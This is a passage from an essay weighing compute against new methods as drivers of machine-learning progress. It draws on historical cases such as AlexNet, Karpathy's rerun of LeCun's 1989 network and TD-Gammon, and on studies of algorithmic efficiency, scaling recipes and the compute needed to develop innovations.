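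Faster hardware greatly shortened this computation. The news model needed perhaps 4 × 10^15 operations, which an H100 could do in a few minutes even with 32-bit arithmetic. By 2016 Google was training LSTM language models on a standard collection of about a billion words, and its best single model reached a perplexity of 30, compared with about 68 for a good n-gram model. The networks had also changed by then, but they still learned numbers to represent words and predicted the next word. Of the four methods, this one supports the compute explanation best, because it had already beaten its rivals in a fair comparison and was held back mainly by the amount of computation it required.

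### Old methods on graphics processors

In 2010 Dan Cireșan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues came close to testing the effect of compute alone. They used ordinary backpropagation to train plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on a graphics card about 40 times as fast as a normal processor. Their best network misclassified 0.35% of the digits that LeCun and colleagues had used in 1998, which was a record.

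The 1998 comparison had included networks of the same general kind, but with two hidden layers instead of five. The best of them misread 2.45% after training on distorted images. Twelve years later the error was one-seventh of that, and the new network, with 12 million weights, would have been far too large to train in 1998. Cireșan's group had more compute and a better way of distorting the training images, which other researchers had published in 2003, but it didn't need a new kind of network.

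In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the more famous case, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Like LeNet-5, it was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, but it had about 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs. In that year's ImageNet competition, an entry that averaged the predictions of several such networks missed the right category in its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

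Training AlexNet once took about 5 × 10^17 operations, over 100,000 times as many as training LeNet-5. The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed about 1,100 years, and a thousand of them working together perfectly would still have needed more than a year. Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1998, even with the right ideas.

Researchers in the 1990s would also have lacked the photographs to train a network like AlexNet. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, having collected pictures from the internet and paid large numbers of people online to check them. It has 14 million images of more than 21,000 concepts, according to a University of Illinois timeline. Caltech-101, a widely used earlier set, had only about 9,000 images. Without special measures, AlexNet overfitted badly even on 1.2 million photographs (it memorised them at the expense of recognising new ones),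 so it would probably have been useless with 9,000.

The timing also suggests that data and compute were the main limits. Programming GPUs for general calculations became fairly easy in 2007, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If ideas had been much scarcer, a result like AlexNet's might have taken longer. But a couple of useful ideas also arrived during those years, so we can't tell from the dates whether AlexNet would have won without them.

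### Hinton's list

In talks during the 2010s, Hinton listed four problems with earlier work on neural networks, only one of which was a lack of compute. He said labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow. The other two were problems with ideas: researchers set the starting weights badly and used the wrong nonlinearity.

A nonlinearity is the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Networks usually used an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of this curve at every layer, and the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, this factor alone reduces the gradient to at most (1/4)^10, or about a millionth, so the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive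 and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

Starting weights can cause a similar problem. If a unit adds up F inputs and its starting weights have variance v, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about F × v. With 100 inputs and weights of typical size 0.05, that factor is 100 × 0.0025, which is again 1/4. Weights that are too large make the signal explode instead. Setting v to about 1/F keeps the variance steady.

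Some researchers already knew part of this. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues used smaller starting weights for units with more inputs, stretched their S-shaped curve to keep its slope reasonable, and warned about its flat ends. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a function much like ReLU in 1969. Hinton's last two items may therefore reflect how slowly useful ideas spread as much as a failure to have them.

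A better method can also save compute. On a small set of images, the AlexNet team found that a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with an S-shaped activation function. That gain is useful but small beside the 100,000-fold difference in compute between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. ReLUs might matter more in a deeper network, where an S-shaped function could stop training altogether.

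Six years before AlexNet, LeCun (2006), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, credited machine learning and Moore's Law with renewing the contact between computer vision and the study of biological vision. He put machine learning first but didn't say how much each had contributed.

### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to measure some of this by rebuilding the first of LeCun's two 1989 networks and then improving it while keeping its size almost the same. The original digits seem to have disappeared, so he shrank digits from the 1998 set to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers of training and test images as the original.

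| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Published result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern measure of error for training | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| And a modern method of adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| And dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Reconstruction with more data only | 50,000 | 2.74% |
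| All the modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout, which AlexNet also used, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Karpathy credited most of the last improvement to dropout. He found that replacing the S-shaped curve with ReLU made little difference by itself, which makes sense in such a shallow network.

Better methods removed about 61% of the reconstruction's errors without new data. Seven times as much data, with the original methods, removed a third. Doing both removed 69%, so some of the benefits overlapped. Running the original training for longer, which added only compute, achieved very little.

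The speed-up was much larger than any of the gains in accuracy. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. He thought a GPU could make training another 100 times faster if he reorganised the calculation, but simply moving the program to a powerful GPU made it slower, because the network was tiny and handled one image at a time.

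This is the best evidence that a shortage of ideas also held back the work on digits. His improved version took almost four times as long to train, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the 1989 machine, but a group could still have run 30 such experiments a year on one computer. Shifting the images by a pixel is an especially simple idea, and it helped as much as anything else he tried. LeCun's group was using distorted images by 1998, so they found a similar idea fairly soon.

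Karpathy already knew what would work, whereas somebody in 1989 would also have had to try many useless changes, at up to 12 days each. Small differences in the table don't mean much. With 2,007 test images, the gap between 4.09% and 4.38% is only five or six images. Karpathy also compared his versions on the test images themselves, which could make the later ones look slightly better than they are.

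He also ran out of improvements, and thought that going much further would take a larger network, and so a bigger computer than anyone had in 1989. Some well-known later ideas didn't help at this size. He couldn't get a miniature Transformer for images to match the old convolutional design, and methods such as ResNet's shortcuts mostly help larger networks. A researcher who had thought of these ideas in 1989 would probably have dropped them. Anyone can check the exercise with little compute, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* turns it into lessons for students.

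### A small program that beat experts

Like the cheque reader, TD-Gammon was a neural network of the 1990s that worked well on a small computer. Gerald Tesauro of IBM presented it in 1992, and it learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move it adjusted its estimate of the chance of winning towards the estimate it made for the next position, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Later versions had up to 80 hidden units and played up to 1.5 million games. One of them lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Expert players changed some of their opening moves because of TD-Gammon.

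Training the largest version of TD-Gammon took roughly 5 × 10^13 operations, assuming about 20 possible moves per turn and 55 turns per game. An H100 could do the arithmetic in a few seconds. TD-Gammon got close to the best human players with very little compute by today's standards, at a time when learning programs for Go were weak.

Tesauro's success in backgammon left people unsure how far his method would go. Researchers who tried the same approach in chess and Go had much less success, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair gave this view some support in 1997. They replaced Tesauro's learning method with a much cruder one, which made small random changes to a network and kept those that won, and still got a respectable player. They suggested that the dice help by forcing a program to explore many different positions. Self-play eventually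 worked for Go, but with deep networks and an enormous amount of computation.

### Ideas that compute did not rescue

The methods discussed so far, like Sutskever's hardware examples, are all successes, which biases the comparison. Suppose researchers abandoned 200 methods in the 1990s, and ten of them work well with a million times as much compute. Anyone who studies only those ten will find that each one lacked compute. But a lab with a modern computer in 1995 would have had 200 methods to try, and 190 would have failed.

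Genetic programming may be an example of an idea that didn't fail for lack of compute. It breeds computer programs by combining and randomly changing the ones that do best on a task. In 1999 John Koza, one of its main supporters, had a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors, far more than LeCun's group used for LeNet-5. Genetic programming produced some impressive designs for electronic circuits, but it never became a general method for speech, vision or language, even with the huge increase in compute since then. Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network that Hinton helped invent in the 1980s, are also little used for large systems today, despite decades of faster hardware, although they helped revive interest in deep networks around 2006.

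Even the LeNet-5 paper contains ideas that didn't become widely used when more compute was available. About half of it concerns graph transformer networks (unrelated to the Transformer), in which each module passes on a graph of possible readings of a cheque instead of a single answer. LeCun and colleagues credit this design with part of their system's success. They also gave LeNet-5 target outputs based on small hand-drawn pictures of each character, and trained it with a method that used information about curvature. Few people use any of these ideas today, though convolution and backpropagation, which are also in the paper, are widely used. A reader in 1998 would have had trouble telling which parts would last.

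This weakens the claim that the 1990s had plenty of good ideas and lacked only the machines, though compute may still have been important for the ideas that did succeed. A field with many bad ideas and a few good ones would have needed a lot of compute, or very good taste, to find the good ones.

### Re-runs that would settle more

Karpathy could test only a small network. A more informative experiment would enlarge LeNet-5's design to AlexNet's size and train it on the same photographs with the same compute. It would keep the S-shaped curve, the 1998 starting weights and the 1998 training method, and leave out dropout. If its error were below the second-placed team's 26.2%, compute and data would have been enough to win in 2012 without the newer ideas. If it failed to train or overfitted badly, the last two items on Hinton's list would deserve more of the credit. The experiment would take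 less than a day on one modern GPU.

Similar tests could work for the other cases. Researchers could train ICSI's single-layer speech network on thousands of hours of recordings, or the 1997 LSTM, which had no forget gate, on the 2014 translation data. Each old method should also get a fair amount of tuning.

In 2023 Gregor Bachmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained plain networks without convolution, similar to those that did poorly on digits in 1998, on millions of photographs. Their best network got 95% right on the small images of CIFAR-10 but only about 58% on ImageNet, far below modern convolutional networks. More compute and data helped the old design a great deal but didn't fully close the gap. Some of the improvement may also have come from the modern methods they used to keep training stable.

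A random sample of dropped methods, like the one that would test Hooker's claim about tools, would also deal with survivorship bias. Researchers could draw it from mid-1990s conference proceedings. Two recent collections would be a convenient starting point, although they contain only the work of famous researchers. cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) has working versions of 58 small learning problems from Schmidhuber's papers, and its *Hinton Problems* (2026) has 53 from Hinton's. All of these versions run on a laptop, so they repeat the old demonstrations at about their original size. Researchers could then give the same methods a million times as much compute and count how many improve.

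## Whether compute or better methods drove progress after 2012

Karpathy kept LeCun's network at about its original size and counted how many errors newer methods removed. Researchers who measure progress since 2012 usually fix a level of performance instead and compare the compute that different methods need to reach it. If an old method needs 100 units of compute and a new one needs 25, the new method is worth a fourfold increase in compute. A lab that adopts it and also doubles its compute has eight times as much "effective compute" as before.

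This puts methods and compute on one scale so that their contributions can be compared, but the multiplication only works if the new method is worth a factor of four at every model size. That seems to be false for the most important innovation of the period.

### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They retrained about a dozen designs from public code, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted the training operations each one needed to get the right category into its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet's test images. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved about every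 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

The 44-fold gain is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Reducing the size of the training steps more smoothly often improved the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold, though it hardly changed their final accuracy.

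The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over the same period, which leaves a factor of 25 for better methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80% of that growth. However, this measure leaves out the value of methods that do things earlier methods couldn't do with any amount of compute. It also misses a lot of engineering, because it counts operations rather than dollars. In one public contest, the cost of training an image network to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly because contestants used their processors more efficiently.

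Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had to work differently, since nobody could afford to retrain hundreds of language models. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or news text, and started from a scaling law:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could avoid. They let N and D count for more each year, as if a model from 2020 were bigger and had been trained on more text than an identical one from 2015. The yearly increase that best fits the results is the rate of algorithmic progress. They compared about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that accurately predicted the errors of models they had left out of the fit.

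By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute grew roughly ten million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the progress. An earlier study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attributed between 25% and 70% of progress in image recognition to methods.

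The formula makes the especially doubtful assumption that everyone who published in the same year had equally good methods. If the labs with the biggest computers also had the best methods, the formula can't separate the effects of compute and methods on the error. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

### Removing the innovations one by one

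Nobody had shown which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by replacing the parts of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older versions, one at a time.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of layers | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
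| AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary marking of word order | The original Transformer's marking | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU nonlinearity | GeLU nonlinearity | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | The original schedule | under 1.05× |

Even these small gains overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but a Transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the unmodified version. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the original Model T, so the swap exaggerates what the new engine contributes by itself.

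The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. Adding generous estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total gain to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The missing factor might come from methods that help more as models grow. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design. If C is the training compute, these formulas fit the best results:

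Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

An error of 1.9 is unavoidable. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's error above that level and 14% of the LSTM's, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows with scale. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

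By contrast, the changes made to Transformers since 2017 help by roughly the same small factor at any scale. A Transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

### The Chinchilla change

The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the text it can be trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow about equally. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this, and the rule is named after it.

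Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the Kaplan formulas give a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formulas give 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

| Training compute (operations) | Compute saved by the Chinchilla recipe |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |

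At 10^18 operations the recipes are almost equally good, so a lab that could only do small runs would have had little reason to care which was right. It is unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan recipe, so the savings in practice could have been smaller.

### From small experiments to 2023

Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the budget of a notable model in 2023, the results look like this:

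| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a multiplicative scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe therefore account for 88% of the gain, and the total of 3,360 is within a factor of seven of 22,000. But most of the 3,360 is extrapolation. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used around 10^17 operations. If the two changes together give a 1,300-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 to match them, over a hundred million times as many as any LSTM in the experiments used.

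Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly over that distance. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves fixed to the measured error at 10^16 operations. The two big changes still account for most of the gain across that range. A better-tuned LSTM might also have a steeper curve, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

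I trust the direction of this result much more than its size. The Transformer's advantage grew within the experiments, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

### Dividing the credit

A scale-dependent improvement has no fixed value, so there is no single correct way to split the credit between the idea and the compute. The fitted curves can show how large the problem is. This table gives the avoidable error of each design with the compute that trained AlexNet and with a 2023 budget:

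| | 5 × 10^17 operations | 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.59 | 1.31 |
| Transformer | 1.95 | 0.76 |

If compute grows first and the lab then switches to Transformers, compute gets 55% of the credit for the total improvement on a multiplicative scale, and the Transformer gets 45%. If the lab switches first, compute gets 77% and the Transformer gets 23%. Compute gets more of the credit in either order, but by very different margins, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other.

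The same problem affects estimates of the yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if researchers invented nothing new and only trained larger versions of the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still improve by about 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer wouldn't improve at all, because mixture of experts gives about a twofold gain at every scale. A long record of fast algorithmic progress could therefore come mostly from using more compute to train Transformers, which were introduced in 2017.

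Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of methods. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases. Another possibility they raise is that researchers found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to work with. If compute had been frozen, researchers might have looked for methods that made better use of small runs, and we can't tell from the record since 2012 what they would have found.

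### Counting the researchers as well

These comparisons leave out the researchers who look for better methods. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* includes them and measures progress more broadly, with an index that combines records on 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. The index rises when someone beats a record and also when researchers add a new benchmark, so it partly measures how active the field is.

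The paper's Cobb–Douglas model gives compute an elasticity of 0.20 and labour an elasticity of 0.80, so 1% more researchers would raise output four times as much as 1% more compute. Yet the paper concludes that Moore's law is the dominant factor driving progress. In this model, researchers were the bottleneck, but compute produced most of the progress because it grew much faster than the number of researchers. If compute doubles every two years for twenty years, it grows about a thousandfold, which multiplies output by 4. Doubling the number of researchers over the same period would multiply output by only 1.7.

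The 0.80, however, is the share of value that American research and development organisations in general pay to their staff, not a measurement of AI research. Frontier companies spend much more of their money on processors, so their elasticity for compute should be higher. The model also assumes that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, though Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

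With those assumptions, the model predicts the growth of papers and patents fairly well. An elasticity of 0.20 and a two-year doubling of compute imply a doubling every ten years, which is about the rate at which papers and patents grew. Benchmark results improved much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. The extra growth could come from AI's rising share of computing, more efficient methods, or both, and the model can't separate them.

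### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had led the 2024 study, collected the newer estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They came from Aaron Scher, the team of Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and another team that Ho led. His own guess was tenfold a year for all of training, including post-training.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy tests, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, a third of what multiplying the two gains would give.

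| Estimate | Covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho's 2025 team | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
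| Ho's own guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2–200× |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, some are personal judgements, and the one for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the change of a quarter in the exponent gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling prices of open models.

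Scale explains some of the disagreement. Patel and Han trained small models, so they would have missed most of the benefit of methods that help mainly at large scale. They point out that many changes to Transformers were useful because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which saves no compute in a small run. Small models might instead overstate the benefit of better text, since they have little capacity to spare for bad data.

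Estimates of progress also depend on the choice of test, because developers can prepare training data that suits a particular benchmark, which makes progress look faster there than in general use. Public figures for training compute are scarce, so a few odd comparisons can dominate a result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

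Some of the apparent saving in compute depends on compute used earlier to train another model. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute, but it could not have been trained this way without BERT. In estimates that count only the small model's compute, the saving appears as better software.

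*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gain credited to better algorithms comes from data, and Ho largely agrees. If so, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. But improvements in data and improvements in method overlap. Some of the best recent datasets rely on a program trained to predict which web pages will improve a model, and filtering data this way is also a change of method.

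### Did methods improve more slowly after 2020?

Sutskever places an age of research before 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to about 2025. If these periods reflect changes in the methods themselves and not just in the mood of the field, efficiency should have improved more slowly in the second period.

The record of new architectures fits his account. The Transformer dates from 2017, and no later change that Gundlach and colleagues measured had nearly as large an effect. The Chinchilla recipe arrived in 2022, but it concerned how to scale models, not their architecture. The rates of improvement also fit. The 44-fold gain in image recognition works out at about 1.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2019, with the training photographs unchanged, while the newer recipes that Patel and Han tested gained 1.24-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. This comparison is rough, because it sets language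 against image recognition and because the first years after AlexNet may have offered unusually easy improvements.

Millidge also has the impression that progress from 2022 to 2024 came mostly from scaling up models and data, and that changes of method were starting to matter more again by 2025.

The evidence on total efficiency suggests the opposite. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is faster than the earlier gain in image recognition. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, improved results on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though they cost more to run. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks software progress may have sped up. The 2024 study can't show whether the pace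 changed, because its main formula assumes a constant rate for the whole period.

Growth in compute doesn't clearly distinguish the two periods either. The 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 is about eightfold a year. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year on average since 2010. The two figures cover different sets of models, but neither suggests that scaling began in 2020.

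So Sutskever seems to be right that few important architectures appeared between 2020 and 2025. The claim that methods in general improved more slowly has much weaker support, and it depends heavily on whether better data counts as a better method.

### Swapping old and new

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment that compared the contributions of software and hardware to solving logic puzzles. A team ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern machines. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware had helped about equally.

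A similar swap would test the extrapolated LSTM curve. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak could perform 10^21 operations in about a month, so a few dozen could train an LSTM with that much compute in days. An LSTM would probably use the chips less efficiently, but a frontier company could still easily afford the experiment, which would require careful tuning at several smaller sizes as well. If the LSTM did much better than its curve predicts, the estimate of 3,360 would be too high, and compute would deserve more of the credit for progress since 2012.

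To compare the periods, researchers could extend Patel and Han's grid back to 2012 and up to much larger models, and train every year's recipe at every scale. They could then compare the gains before and after 2020 at the same compute, measuring the effects of data and model changes separately. Frontier companies could help by publishing data that outsiders can't see. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the training compute of models released since 2024, the compute used after pre-training, and estimates of efficiency at several scales.

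## How much compute a new idea needs, and whether researchers can replace it

Sutskever's argument depends on c, the compute needed to test one idea convincingly, but his evidence that c is small was a handful of famous successes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated c for a much longer list of methods. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation focused on the risk of AI catastrophes, and he wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow the search for better methods.

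### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett started from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they were developed from. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used, which excluded methods that researchers often cite but rarely need. For each innovation, he used the original paper to calculate the total number of operations needed to train every model in it, including the variants that test one part at a time. He also recorded the hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that all the chips could perform together.

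A new idea can need many chips but few operations. ZeRO, a 2019 method, splits the numbers that training keeps in memory across many GPUs. It gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so its inventors could show that it worked without training a model to the end. They still needed chips with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they could be tested without a full training run.

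| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| Tensor parallelism, which splits single layers among GPUs | 2019 | 7 × 10^22 | 64,000 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
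| Chinchilla recipe | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | not known |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not known |

Assuming that all 18 variants used as much compute as the base model gives a rough total more than twice the figure for the Transformer. Such counts are probably accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

Among the innovations that required substantial computation, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year, but the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more money. Even so, about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a legal limit of GPT-2's training compute per project, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically, and that American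 export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

Sorting his list by date makes that conclusion look less certain. This table uses a limit of 10^21 operations, a little less than GPT-2 needed.

| Date of innovation | Number | Within 10^21 operations | Median, leaving out negligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 12 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 × 10^21 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 6 × 10^21 |
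| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

A compute limit at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all eight innovations from 2024. The one that used the least compute, DeepSeek's method of balancing experts without a penalty, took 2.8 × 10^21 operations. But seven of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta, the companies whose models are in the study. A company planning to use a method in its next model has good reason to test it more thoroughly than an outsider would, and it has the chips to do so. The rise in compute therefore partly reflects who did the testing.

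The compute needed to test ideas has also grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which has risen four- to fivefold a year. The experiments reported for all 36 innovations total about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or two-fifths of DeepSeek-V3's main training run. At the speed of that run, DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could have run them all in about three weeks, and those for the most compute-intensive innovation in less than six days. A university group with eight H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would have needed nearly four years for that one innovation. Sutskever's claim therefore looks right for companies, at least for published experiments, and increasingly wrong for universities.

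### What the published totals leave out

The totals cover only experiments that researchers chose to report, so they omit most failed attempts. If each innovation actually took ten times the published compute, the number within 10^21 operations would fall from 18 to 14. If each took a hundred times as much, the number would still be 11. The count changes so little because the totals vary widely and because nine of the innovations needed hardware but hardly any operations.

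This result is less robust to missing hardware data, because 13 entries have no hardware figure, including six of the seven that took more than 10^23 operations. Of the other 23, 13 would fit on eight H100s. If the ten entries that took the most operations among those with no figure needed more hardware than that, and the other three didn't, 44% of all 36 entries would fit. A limit on operations mainly rules out methods that need large training runs, whereas a limit on hardware rules out ways of dividing work among many chips. Only about a third of the innovations would satisfy both limits.

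Another omission is the compute needed to check later that an innovation still works in a bigger model. The list allows a rough comparison in two cases. Training a model to fill in a missing passage, which is useful for editing code, took 6.6 × 10^22 operations to develop, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22 to validate it. For predicting several tokens at once, DeepSeek's own experiments used a little under half as much compute as the original ones. Follow-up work in these cases took roughly as much compute as the invention, but both inventions had themselves needed a lot of it. The ratio could be far higher for an idea that began on one GPU.

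Barnett's totals are lower limits on the compute researchers used, but they may exceed what researchers needed. Researchers tend to use the compute they have, and Barnett points out that they could have run smaller experiments or stopped hopeless ones earlier. His list also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, which may have taken more or less compute.

Universities produced only seven of the 36 innovations, although many of the 36 needed little compute. This count may understate their share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Researchers with a thousand GPUs can also more easily think of methods that save money at that scale. But if universities lacked only compute, they should have produced more of the innovations that needed little of it.

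### Muon, from half an hour to weeks

Muon, a method of adjusting a network's weights, isn't on the list, but it is a good example of an idea that needed little compute at first. Most such methods keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon instead treats a layer's momentum as one matrix, M = UΣV^T. U and V only rotate or reflect, while Σ stretches by a different amount in each direction. Muon replaces these amounts with 1 and uses UV^T as the step.

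For example, if the momentum would move a layer a hundred times as far in one direction as in another, Muon moves it equally far in both, so a few strong directions don't dominate the update. Calculating UV^T exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

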